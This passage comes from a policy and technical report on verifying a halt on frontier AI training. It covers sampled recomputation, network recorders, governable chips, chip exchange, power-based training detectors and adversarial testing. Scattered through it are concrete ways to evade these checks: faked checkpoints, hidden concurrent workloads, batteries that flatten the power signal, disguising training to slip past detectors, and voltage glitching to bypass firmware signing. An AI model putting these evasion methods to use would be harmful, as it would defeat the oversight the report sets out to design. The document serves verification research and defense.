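If the company had used its chips for something else during 100 of the segments and invented the checkpoints, the inspectors' sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those segments. If the company had faked only 10 segments, the chance would be 26 percent. Ten segments amount to 10^23 FLOP, as much as the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model. To raise the chance of finding one of those 10 to 97 percent, inspectors would have to draw 300 segments, and the facility would need almost three months to check them.

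Cankaya suggests that the three sets of computers might fit into as few as three racks. That may be enough to check inference, but a rack with 72 H100-equivalents would take four days to repeat one segment of this run. Shorter segments would take less time to repeat but would require storing more checkpoints.

A second, undeclared run on the same chips would be harder to find. If the company's software could reach 45 percent of top speed while the company declared 40, the undeclared run could use 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP over 29 days. That is more than the MIRI draft allows for a whole training run, and every sampled segment would still match. To rule this out, inspectors need a good estimate of how efficiently the declared work could have run, which Baker and colleagues also count as an open problem. Power readings would help. Inspectors can also fill a machine's free memory with random data and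 ask for pieces of it back, which leaves no room for a second model. Cankaya estimates this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks, so inspectors could not do it constantly.

The company would also have to get the secret model out of the cluster. The transfer would pass through the tap, and the company would have to explain it if inspectors drew the matching hashes.

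### Security features in the chips

Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing. The chip runs code that both sides have approved, keeps the data hidden while it works, and signs a statement of what it ran. These statements could do the same job as the tap's hashes. Harack and colleagues think this approach could start quickly because owners would not have to install new recorders.

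Governments would have to believe the signature, which means Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's design and Washington would have to trust Huawei's. A chip's owner also has physical possession of it and plenty of time to attack it. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-equipped state. New security features could be stronger, but Harack and colleagues expect chips with them to take several years to become a meaningful part of the world's AI compute, so relying on these features would require replacing much of the hardware.

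One compromise is to attach a secure processor next to an existing chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the chip connects to. It would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. Since then, Amodo has published tests only of individual parts, such as the hashing device.

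### Inspectors with legal access

All of this equipment depends on people who can enter the building to check that no cable bypasses a tap, watch what visitors and technicians touch, and take optical parts to a laboratory at short notice. Cankaya assumes continuous physical monitoring because no seal or sensor can yet guarantee that a capable state has not tampered with a device. Because an inspector could be a spy, inspection teams would include people of different backgrounds who watch each other.

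Few governments could grant this access without new laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has sent international inspectors into private factories since 1997, is a useful precedent. American law allows the government to obtain a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection. But the Senate insisted that samples collected in the United States never go to a foreign laboratory. The United States might well apply the same rule to model checkpoints, which would favor checking them inside the company's own data center over sending them to a neutral one.

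Inspectors would also need an agreed procedure for mismatches, because a failed check could mean cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya warns that the checks will deter nobody if a cheating government can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every bug as a violation. The two sides would have to run the system long enough to learn which errors are normal.

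No international inspectorate for AI data centers exists, and few people have the skills to staff one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on confidential computing, recomputation and sensors. Whistleblower programs and interviews with staff need less preparation, so governments could start them first.

### What the Oxford and RAND studies expect

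Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could verify compliance with rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their analysis makes four pessimistic assumptions: that companies can spread training over many distant sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty has to cover even those uses. They propose two routes, confidential computing in existing chips and new recorders on networks, both of which also need the neutral data center.

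The study's shorter estimates apply to parts of the system. Devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and deploy, but Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about how much network recorders would cost at scale and how long they would take. In their summary, they rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. So the "few years" start when governments commit money and people, which they have not yet done.

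Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself once fully developed, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log what chips do for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
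| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Check that declared work is real and adds up to the site's total | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
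| Interviews | Find contradictions between staff accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Look for violations without the other side's help | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The RAND paper covers a narrower problem than the Oxford study. It deals with rules on using thousands of AI chips over several months, but 1,000 H100-equivalents can reach the MIRI draft's limit in one month. A regime that passed every test Baker and colleagues set could therefore still miss training runs that the draft forbids. They also expect that evading the three technical layers will remain possible until research makes substantial progress, although the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance sooner.

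The two studies agree that verification is possible but that nobody can do it yet. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Miles Brundage is an author of both and Aaron Scher of MIRI worked on the Oxford study. Tests in which attackers try to fool the hardware will provide stronger evidence. Amodo Design reports that the startup Lucid Computing is running such tests on racks of H100 servers with a government-funded team of attackers.

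### Which parts depend on which

Much of the system has to be built in a fixed order. Re-running a sample proves nothing unless the company committed to its data beforehand, and those commitments prove little if a second cable bypasses the tap. Even if every recorder works, the accounts are unreliable if the chip registry is incomplete.

| Component | What it needs first | Needed for the first permitted runs? |
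|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with legal access | A treaty and national laws | Yes |
| Chip registry | Inspectors, factory records and sales records | Yes |
| Network recorders | Inspectors to check the cabling and guard the site | Yes, unless both sides trust the chips' own statements |
| Trusted facility | Agreement on its location and hardware | Yes |
| Re-running of samples | Commitments, reproducible training software and the trusted facility | Yes |
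| Power sensors and memory checks | Recordings of permitted work made under supervision | Yes, to find undeclared work |
| Remote location checks | Chips that keep their keys secret | No, if inspectors can visit |
| New security features in chips | New designs and years of production | No |

The minimum that has to be built is much smaller if governments let training resume at only a few sites. Each licensed cluster could sit inside a single fence, with recorders on its outside links, so nobody would have to tap the much faster links between its chips. Inspectors would live nearby and check one declared run at a time. All other large sites would stay switched off or, once inference checks worked, run only approved models. Governments would still have to keep searching for hidden chips, because even perfect checks at licensed sites would not detect them.

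Such a start would permit some training long before a worldwide system was ready, but companies without a licensed site would have to wait or rent time from a competitor. Without waiting for the other pieces, companies can make their training software reproducible now, and governments can draft the laws on access while engineers test the recorders.

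## Making chips during the halt to replace ones that cannot be verified

Governments could restart some training at a few fenced sites using chips they already have. Millions of other chips would stay switched off or under close watch until inspectors had a cheaper way to check them. Replacing those chips with governable ones would make inspection cheaper, but only if factories kept making them during the halt. Stopping AI chip production would cap the compute that inspectors have to watch but leave them with hardware that wasn't designed for inspection.

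### What a governable chip would do

The most developed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor.

To show that a training run stayed within a compute limit, each guarantee processor would log what its AI chip did and recompute a small sample to check the log. The processors would then combine their logs and sign a statement that the model took less than, say, 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion report on the engineering, suggests a processor fast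 enough to double-check one of the 192 computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the chip's work.

The same hardware could enforce rules, for example through offline licensing, with a new license due every three months. Changes to the rules could require signatures from several governments, so neither Washington nor Beijing could change them alone. If someone broke into the enclosure, the hardware would erase the secret key that signs the statements, and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

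Inspectors would have to watch the factories to make sure nobody built in a flaw. A third report in the series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests thorough tests on a random sample of about one finished device in a thousand. If a government slipped 1,000 rigged devices into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. That is weak protection for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a limit that 1,000 H100-equivalents can exceed in a month. Testing one device in 200 would raise the chance to more than 99 percent, but the tests include expensive, detailed imaging of the chips.

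### How long new designs take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add this hardware to all leading designs. The new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when chipmakers start.

The second part of that estimate applies better to a race than to a halt. It assumes the world's compute will grow so fast that older chips soon stop mattering at the frontier, and Petrie and Aarne note that slower growth would lengthen the estimate. Under a fixed ban, old chips would still matter however many newer ones existed elsewhere, so governments would have to take the old ones out of service rather than wait for better chips to outclass them.

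Scher and colleagues divide the time differently. They expect research on secure on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years, and they cite an estimate of about four more years to produce the new chips, for a total of six to nine. They think modifying old chips could be faster, taking one to two years after the research if inspectors already know where the chips are, for a total of three to seven.

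Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build by 2030. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated workload checks that rely on AI chips' own security features as needing more research before governments could use them. Most chips now going into data centers will therefore be old stock when a halt begins, made before these mechanisms were ready.

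### Add-on devices for existing chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to make chips governable. Three of them work on chips that already exist.

| Approach | Time needed | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Software using existing security features | Shortest; early versions exist | Run other software, or attack the chip physically |
| New firmware, the low-level code that operates a chip | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Trick the chip into accepting altered firmware |
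| A device added to the chip or server | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Disconnect the device or bypass it |
| Hardware built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years to displace old chips | Keep using old chips |

Firmware is easy to distribute, but chips with secure startup accept only code that the manufacturer has signed, so Nvidia or its suppliers would have to help. An attacker with physical access can sometimes bypass this protection by disturbing the chip's voltage while the chip is checking the signature.

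Petrie and Aarne's preferred add-on device is the network card, which handles traffic between servers. Other companies can make one, and Amazon already uses its own cards in Nvidia's server racks. However, an owner might connect the chips by another route, so the card and the chips would need a secure enclosure.

The enclosure can either show inspectors afterwards that someone has opened it (tamper-evident) or disable the chip when opened (tamper-responsive). Petrie and Aarne think engineers could have a tamper-evident version ready for existing data centers in one to three years, using seals, locks and cameras. It would deter a government that wants to cheat secretly, but one that openly left the agreement could break the seals and keep working chips. Only a tamper-responsive enclosure would prevent that. IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices with the highest American rating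 for this kind of protection. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state, and an enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat.

Petrie and Aarne put the development cost of a working system at $10 million to $100 million. The higher figure is about 3 percent of what 100,000 H100s cost in 2025. The cost per chip is less certain. They guess that owners would accept an extra 1 to 2 percent normally, 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent with strong political support, but these are design targets, not measured costs. If rival governments each insisted on their own guarantee processor in every device, the extra cost might rise from 5 to 10 percent.

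Recorders at the edge of a cluster are a cheaper alternative because they cover many chips at once. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But these recorders stop being useful once someone moves the chips to another building. A governable chip would still be restricted after a move, so it is more valuable when governments have less trust in each other's guards.

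### How fast the old chips would disappear

Suppose the world has 20 million old chips when the halt begins and factories add 10 million governable ones each year. Old chips go out of service continuously at 20 percent a year, so 20 × e^(−0.2t) million remain after t years. None of the new chips wear out during the period.

| Years since the start | Old chips (millions) | Governable chips (millions) | Total (millions) | Governable share |
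|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 1 | 16.4 | 10 | 26.4 | 38% |
| 2 | 13.4 | 20 | 33.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 11.0 | 30 | 41.0 | 73% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 50 | 57.4 | 87% |

After three years, 73 percent of chips are governable, but the total number of chips has doubled and 11 million old ones remain. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 0.1 percent of the remaining old chips were missing, a secret project would have 11,000 of them, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under three days.

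Now suppose that nobody may receive a new chip without handing in an old one. If factories make 10 million chips a year, replacing all 20 million old ones takes two years, and the total stays at 20 million throughout. For the same output, this rule removes the old chips much faster than waiting for them to wear out.

The retirement rate in the example is probably too high for the first years. A rate of 20 percent means an average life of five years, which is within the three to six years that Epoch AI gives as typical for Nvidia's chips. But sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Few of those chips are near the end of their lives, so without an exchange rule, more than 11 million chips would probably remain after three years.

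The example also assumes that governable chips are ready on the first day. If they take two years to design and factories keep making ordinary chips in the meantime, the old stock grows to about 30 million and the swap ends five years into the halt. If the factories stop until the new design is ready, only 13.4 million old chips are left, and the swap ends about three years and four months into the halt. But users lose a third of the world's AI chips before the first replacement arrives.

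Replacing old chips one for one would increase total compute, because newer chips are faster. Epoch AI found that shipments of Broadcom's TPUs rose by about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. Suppose each old chip in the example equals one H100 and each new one is 2.3 times as fast, like Nvidia's B200. A one-for-one swap would then raise the world's compute from 20 million to 46 million H100-equivalents. Without any exchange rule, it would reach 80 million in three years.

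Governments could avoid this by exchanging chips according to computing power. About 8.7 million new chips would then replace all 20 million old ones, and the factories could make them in just over ten months. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly limited the total tonnage of each navy's largest warships, so a country could not replace its old ships with the same number of much bigger ones.

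The real stock is larger than in the example. Including Nvidia's expected shipments for 2026, it comes to about 43 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting retired chips. At the same rate of production, Nvidia could replace that amount in just under two years. That assumes every new chip is governable and the factories run at full capacity, neither of which would be true when a halt began.

### Whether to keep the factories open

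Keeping the factories open preserves the skills and equipment needed to make governable chips. If packaging plants closed for two years, their engineers would find other work, and the companies would have to rebuild their teams before producing any replacement chips. A chipmaker that expects to sell millions of governable chips also has much more reason to finish the design and share technical details with inspectors than one that has lost its AI business.

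Continued production also benefits chip users. Without it, the example's stock would fall by 45 percent in three years, and hospitals, companies and researchers would compete for the remaining chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the right to make and own AI chips gives countries a reason to join an agreement, since countries outside it would be cut off from supply. They also point out that a production ban would still require factory inspections to confirm that plants had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

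The main argument against production is that unused compute would build up and become available all at once when training resumed, a problem often called compute overhang. In the example with faster chips and no exchange rule, the world has four times as much compute after three years. If training methods also became 50 percent more efficient each year, as Rahman assumes for the MIRI treaty, each unit of compute would be 3.4 times as effective by then. Developers could then train models with the equivalent of more than 13 times the compute available when the halt began. With an exchange based on computing power, the increase would be only 3.4-fold, all from better methods.

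Compute would grow more without a halt. If the stock doubled every nine months, as sales have, it would be 16 times larger after three years, not counting gains from better methods. A halt reduces the total increase but could concentrate it in the first weeks after the halt ends, when the rules are new and inspectors have the least experience. Governments could spread out the increase by licensing only a small part of the stock at first. Governable chips would make this limit easier to enforce if the old chips were gone.

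More production also means more chips to lose track of. If 0.1 percent of 10 million new chips disappeared each year, 10,000 would go missing annually. The missing chips would be less useful to a secret project than ordinary ones if they stopped working when their licenses expired. But governments would be relying on enclosures that no state has yet seriously tried to break.

Working factories also make it easier to abandon the agreement. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave by returning to ordinary ones. Scher and colleagues write that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to attempt superintelligence. They decided that this extra protection did not clearly justify dismantling both, because they think inspectors can track chips and check their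 use. Someone who doubts that inspectors can do this has a good reason to prefer closing the factories, at least until a governable design is ready.

### Exchange, storage and chips that only run models

Inspectors would have to collect the old chips before owners could switch on the new ones. Otherwise both would be in use for a while, and some old chips might never be handed over. Inspectors would then have to destroy the collected chips or lock them away. The MIRI draft's rules for broken chips would help, because they also forbid anyone to reuse parts without permission. Without that rule, memory taken from surrendered chips could supply a hidden factory.

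An exchange could also bring in some undeclared chips. Someone holding smuggled H100s might hand them in if that were the only way to get newer chips, especially with an amnesty. The offer would not tempt a government that hid chips in order to cheat.

Governments could put the old chips in sealed storage instead of destroying them. Owners would keep their property, and engineers could later fit the chips with add-on devices and return them to service. Storage also makes a halt easier to begin, since nobody has to destroy billions of dollars of hardware for an agreement that may collapse.

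However, a government that broke the seals on a million stored H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP about a month after getting them running. The chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts, so storing them far from any data center would slow the government down, though it could still make room by removing governable chips from existing sites. The seals and cameras only need to reveal a breach early enough for other countries to respond. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the tamper-proof cameras the International Atomic Energy Agency uses are not commercially available, and suggests an ordinary security camera with built-in digital certificates as a substitute. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be broken, though it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a site's chips unnoticed.

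Factories could also make chips that are fit only for running models. These would serve users during the halt and add less to the compute available for training afterwards. Scher and Thiergart include them among the tools whose development has to start early. Until they exist, slowing the connections between ordinary chips is a partial substitute. Even chips that could not train a model at all would help a secret project with reinforcement learning, because it could run the model on them and keep its few unrestricted chips for updating the parameters.

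### What the published plans prescribe

The MIRI draft requires factories to have their chips tracked and lets its Executive Council cap yearly production at a level that replaces aging chips and allows "modest expansion for approved applications". The cap is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. This is close to an exchange of old chips for new ones, except that owners do not have to give up a working old chip for each new one. They can keep using old chips as long as inspectors can verify what the chips are doing.

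Al Ramiah and colleagues include production caps and quotas among the tools for their pause button. Aarne and Petrie, who do not assume a halt, propose a census of existing chips using manufacturers' records. Governments would then recall "some fraction" of the chips to add flexHEG devices, and keep the rest on a register with some oversight. This may be enough for Aarne and Petrie's aim of governing a moving frontier, because chips left outside the system would fall further behind each year. But with a fixed threshold, those chips would become more dangerous each year.

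The MIRI draft would restrict research into better AI chips, so replacement chips could be no better than the best existing designs and a swap would not add much compute. But a governable chip is a new design, and the engineers most able to build one are those who now work on making chips faster. Governments would have to let them add security features while checking that they were not also improving performance.

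## Testing verification tools without frontier-scale training

Before training resumes, both governments will want evidence that the inspection tools can catch a forbidden frontier run. The halt bans runs of that size, so engineers can't simply hide one and see whether inspectors find it. They have to rely on substitutes: small training runs, records from before the halt, simulations, large clusters doing permitted work, and exercises in which one team tries to cheat. If these leave too much doubt, governments could license a few large test runs and destroy the resulting models.

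Some verification tools are easier to test without frontier-scale training than others. A power sensor responds to the timing and intensity of a chip's work, and engineers can reproduce much of that without producing a capable model. It is harder to know how well a tool would work against an evasion method that nobody has tried.

### Small runs

Small training runs are the easiest substitute to arrange. The MIRI draft requires no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP, and the experiments described here all stayed under that limit, so similar research could continue during a halt.

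Several studies tested whether an inspector can tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, in machines with up to eight chips, and fitted a program to recognize training. Then, over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and refitted the program to detect the disguised runs.

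In the last round the attacker could study the program, and some attacks evaded it up to 94 percent of the time. One trick was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows, so that neither window was mostly training. After refitting, the program caught all training hidden by the tricks used in the refitting, but only 43 to 87 percent of training hidden by similar new tricks. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips. All these results assume that the readings are genuine, but the readings come from software that the chip's owner controls. Rahman and Tajdari also describe work by Monfared and colleagues on timing and memory signals that remain useful when the owner may have tampered with the machine.

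An external sensor avoids the problem of faked readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, along with 25 kinds of non-AI work. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The disguise that was hardest to detect updated only a small set of added parameters and mixed these updates with long stretches of inference. A program trained with examples of the other three disguises caught this one 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when a chip updates a model raised that to at least 98 percent. But Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule to catch this disguise, so the higher figure is only weak evidence that the program would catch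 a new one.

Companies don't publish power measurements for whole data centers, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated measurements. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second. Their program searches the site's total power draw for this rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

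| Experiment | Chips | Detection | False alarms | Attempts to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia types, up to 8 chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of non-training samples | 20 families of disguise; 43–87% detection of the hardest unfamiliar ones |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Part of the 3% of errors | Four disguises; 48–88% detection of the hardest without the extra rule |
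| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | One in 8.8 hours | Five disguises, none adjusted to beat the program |
| Kimpson and colleagues | None; simulated data center | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 1% of windows | Eight disguises; the strongest hid 73% of windows |

Kimpson's single-chip H200 test has a weaker false-alarm result than the table suggests, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The test produced no false alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, but a recording that short is compatible with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour.

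Good results on one set of recordings may also fail to carry over to another. Kimpson tested two programs published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from the same type of chip. One program caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also flagged every window in which the chip was reading prompts, a normal part of inference. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed the hardest of the three runs. An inspector could not have predicted from the programs themselves which error each would make.

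### Repeating declared work

Other experiments tested whether inspectors can confirm a declared computation by running it again. This now works well for inference. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that an inspector can exactly reproduce the results of Nvidia chips running common software if they know the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was split between chips, and how many requests the chip handled at once. The exception was some code in which parallel additions finish in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced calculations from four types of Nvidia chip (the L40, L40S, A100 and H100) down to the last bit. When results should match exactly, a cheat cannot pass off a discrepancy as a rounding error.

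*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a more tolerant check for cases where the inspector cannot reproduce the conditions exactly. The company and the inspector use the same random seed, so both should generate nearly the same tokens. In tests on A100 and H200 chips, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. The method reliably detected when a company had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model, usually within 300 tokens. A small change to the setting that controls randomness was harder to detect when the two sides used different chips. The tests used simulated faults, and a deliberate cheat might choose smaller changes.

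Evidence on repeating training comes from smaller models. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,700 training runs on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some simulated cheats tampered with the training or its data, while others skipped training and invented the records. The system wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 percent of honest runs, depending on the type of network. Statistical checks could not tell invented records from honest ones if the cheat had copied genuine statistics. Repeating randomly chosen segments caught the invented records at roughly the rate the sampling formula predicts.

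In the largest demonstration, *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s over 29.5 days. The training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the compute in a 10^25 FLOP run. Anyone can repeat any step of the training on a single machine, including some Apple computers and consumer graphics cards, and check that the result matches exactly. The project tested whether honest work can be repeated, not whether inspectors would catch a dishonest company.

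This exactness made training about five times slower than with ordinary software. At that speed, the 29-day run in the earlier licensed-site example would take almost five months. Much of the slowdown probably comes from requiring identical results on different makes of hardware. Inspectors could avoid that requirement by using the same type of chip as the company. Cankaya cites software that removes one major source of variation in inference but reduces performance by about 20 percent, and DeepSeek says its own version reduces performance very little. Software that did the same for large-scale training, with a similarly small loss of performance, would be among the most useful things engineers could produce during a halt.

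### What carries over from small to large scale

The logic of rerunning sampled training segments carries over best from small models to large ones. The chance of sampling a faked segment depends on how many segments the company faked and how many the inspectors sample, whatever the size of the model. In the *OPEN-1B* project, one machine could reproduce a training step that 48 chips had taken together. Larger models need more complex ways of dividing the work among chips, and each adds calculations that the software must keep in a fixed order. Engineers can test these methods on small models first.

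Some parts of the checks become impractical at frontier scale. Nguyen and colleagues had the verifier train a complete model for comparison, which is partly why the cost was 1.5 to 2.3 times that of one training run. For a frontier model, this would mean training a second frontier model. Repeating only a few segments of the training avoids that expense.

Power signals should become clearer as the number of chips grows, at least when nobody is hiding anything. On a single A100, the rhythm of training changed the power draw by only about 0.4 percent. In the published measurements behind the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, power drops by about 30 percent while many chips exchange results. The combined signal from chips working in step grows in proportion to their number, but independent fluctuations between chips grow only with its square root, so the shared rhythm stands out 100 times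 more on 10,000 chips than on one. This advantage is smaller if chips work out of step, which is one reason training spread over distant sites needs its own tests.

Inspectors can handle random false alarms at a large site by ignoring alarms from single chips, but an update to a company's software might cause the detection program to wrongly flag every chip at once. Small tests with a fixed set of tasks are poor at revealing this kind of shared error.

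A tolerance that seems strict for one chip can be too loose for a large site. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements of A100s to calculate how much extra computing a power meter could miss. In the worst case, the missed computing was 116 percent of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, because hidden work can use a faster format and less energy per operation. When inspectors could repeat the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions on the machine, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. If that percentage held for 10,000 H100s over 29 days, the hidden work could still reach 1.5 × 10^24 operations, more than the MIRI draft allows for an entire training run.

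Tests can also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as companies use more compute to run and adapt models. A tool that works on 2026 training methods would need new tests whenever the permitted methods changed.

### Old records and simulated clusters

Records from before the halt are the only evidence from real frontier training that requires no new run. They can show whether a tool recognizes such training as companies actually did it, including hardware failures, restarts and months of routine maintenance. But the records must be detailed enough. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that their method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Inspectors would also need network traffic measurements and a log of what the chips were running at the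 time. If companies delete these data or never collect them, recreating them during a halt would require breaking it.

Old records contain few, if any, attempts to hide training, because training was legal then. They also come from the companies that inspectors will later check, and a government might suspect its rival of editing them to make a detector miss something. Releasing raw measurements from several companies, along with signed copies made at the time, would reduce this suspicion but not remove it.

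Simulations let researchers test many ways to disguise training with few resources. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight, and only large variations in the amount of work per step seriously weakened detection. The strongest version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but repeated checks over a day still caught 87 percent of runs. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped detection however long monitoring continued. In experiments on a real chip with a 30-million-parameter model, such variations increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent.

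The simulation's model of inference was never checked against measurements from a real site. A cheat might install batteries that discharge while the chips compute and recharge while the chips exchange data, which would make the site's power draw look flat. Inspectors could put a meter between the batteries and the chips, but they would need a real installation to find out whether that works.

The stockpile stewardship program is the best-known example of replacing banned or abandoned tests with simulation. After the United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, its laboratories relied on supercomputers, powerful lasers, X-ray images of imploding components, and underground experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratory directors report each year on whether the weapons remain reliable or need a test. Scientists could check their computer models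 against data from more than 1,000 past explosions, which is a strong argument for preserving frontier training records before a halt.

Stewardship was an easier problem in two respects. The laboratories were mainly maintaining designs they had already tested, while AI developers keep changing how they train models. The scientists also didn't have to contend with anyone trying to deceive them. The program is therefore good evidence that simulation can extend well-documented experience, but weaker evidence that it can catch someone determined to cheat.

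### Large clusters without large training runs

Testing on large clusters that run permitted work can reveal problems that small experiments miss. If people keep using existing models during the halt, inspectors can test their tools on real customers' traffic. The recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed for traffic in and out of a data center has to process millions of packets a second, and testing it at a busy site would show whether it can. Months of testing would also give a realistic false-alarm rate. This testing would not show how often the tools miss hidden training, because inspectors would have no known cases to check them against.

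A halt defined by total FLOP still allows brief training runs on large clusters. At 40 percent of top speed, 10,000 H100s take about 42 minutes to reach the 10^22 FLOP that the MIRI draft permits without approval, and 100,000 H100s take about four minutes. A trillion-parameter model trained with that much compute would process fewer than 2 billion tokens, about 1/9,000 of the 15 trillion in a typical large run, and would be nearly useless. But the chips would exchange data much as they do in frontier training, and 42 minutes is long enough to record many repetitions of the training cycle.

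Longer tests might be possible if the chips did the calculations of training without improving a model. In one of Kimpson's experiments, the chip calculated every update to the model and then discarded it. The detection program flagged this work just as it flagged real training. Governments could run a large cluster for weeks this way, and compare the model's hash before and after to confirm that the model had not changed. The treaty would need an exception for such tests, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody saved the updates elsewhere.

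These exercises could establish whether sensors and recorders work on large clusters, but an untrained or frozen model might produce a slightly different power signal from a model in training. A chip's energy use depends partly on the numbers it multiplies, and those numbers change as a model learns. Engineers could measure the difference on small models, but they would still have to assume that it stays small for frontier models.

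### Exercises in cheating

To estimate how often the tools miss violations, governments need adversarial exercises in which one team tries to pass off forbidden work as permitted work and another team inspects it. The inspectors should not know when the first team will cheat, and on some days that team should follow the rules so that the exercise also measures false alarms. Most of the simulated violations can involve training small models on clusters where this is already legal, with both teams treating that training as forbidden.

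The disguises have to be hard to detect, because testing Kimpson's detector on ordinary training may not reveal that the owner has corrupted the recordings used to set it up. Kimpson therefore recommends tests that resemble the permitted work as closely as real cheating would. Easy tests are still worth running. In one case, the detector had never learned what idle time looked like, but one of the recordings used to set its alarm level included some. The detector missed all 188 hidden episodes without raising a false alarm. Testing it on ordinary training exposed the fault, because it flagged only 0.17 percent of that training.

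Other exercises should test the checks that rerun declared work. Baker and colleagues describe a "glue-ing" attack, in which a company joins segments from different training runs and presents them as one. Each segment might pass on its own, so the exercises should also test whether inspectors notice the joins.

Secrecy is useful here because a government that knows every test could prepare for exactly those. Rahman and Tajdari's attackers did best after studying the detection program. Harack and colleagues list transparent infrastructure with secret test content among the best practices for verification. Both sides could inspect the equipment and the rules while each kept some of its disguises secret until the day of the exercise.

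A tool that catches every hidden run in testing may still miss some in use. If it misses a fraction p of hidden runs, its chance of catching all of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent and n is 300, that chance is about 5 percent. After 300 trials without a miss, inspectors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1 percent.

| Hidden runs tried, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence |
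|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

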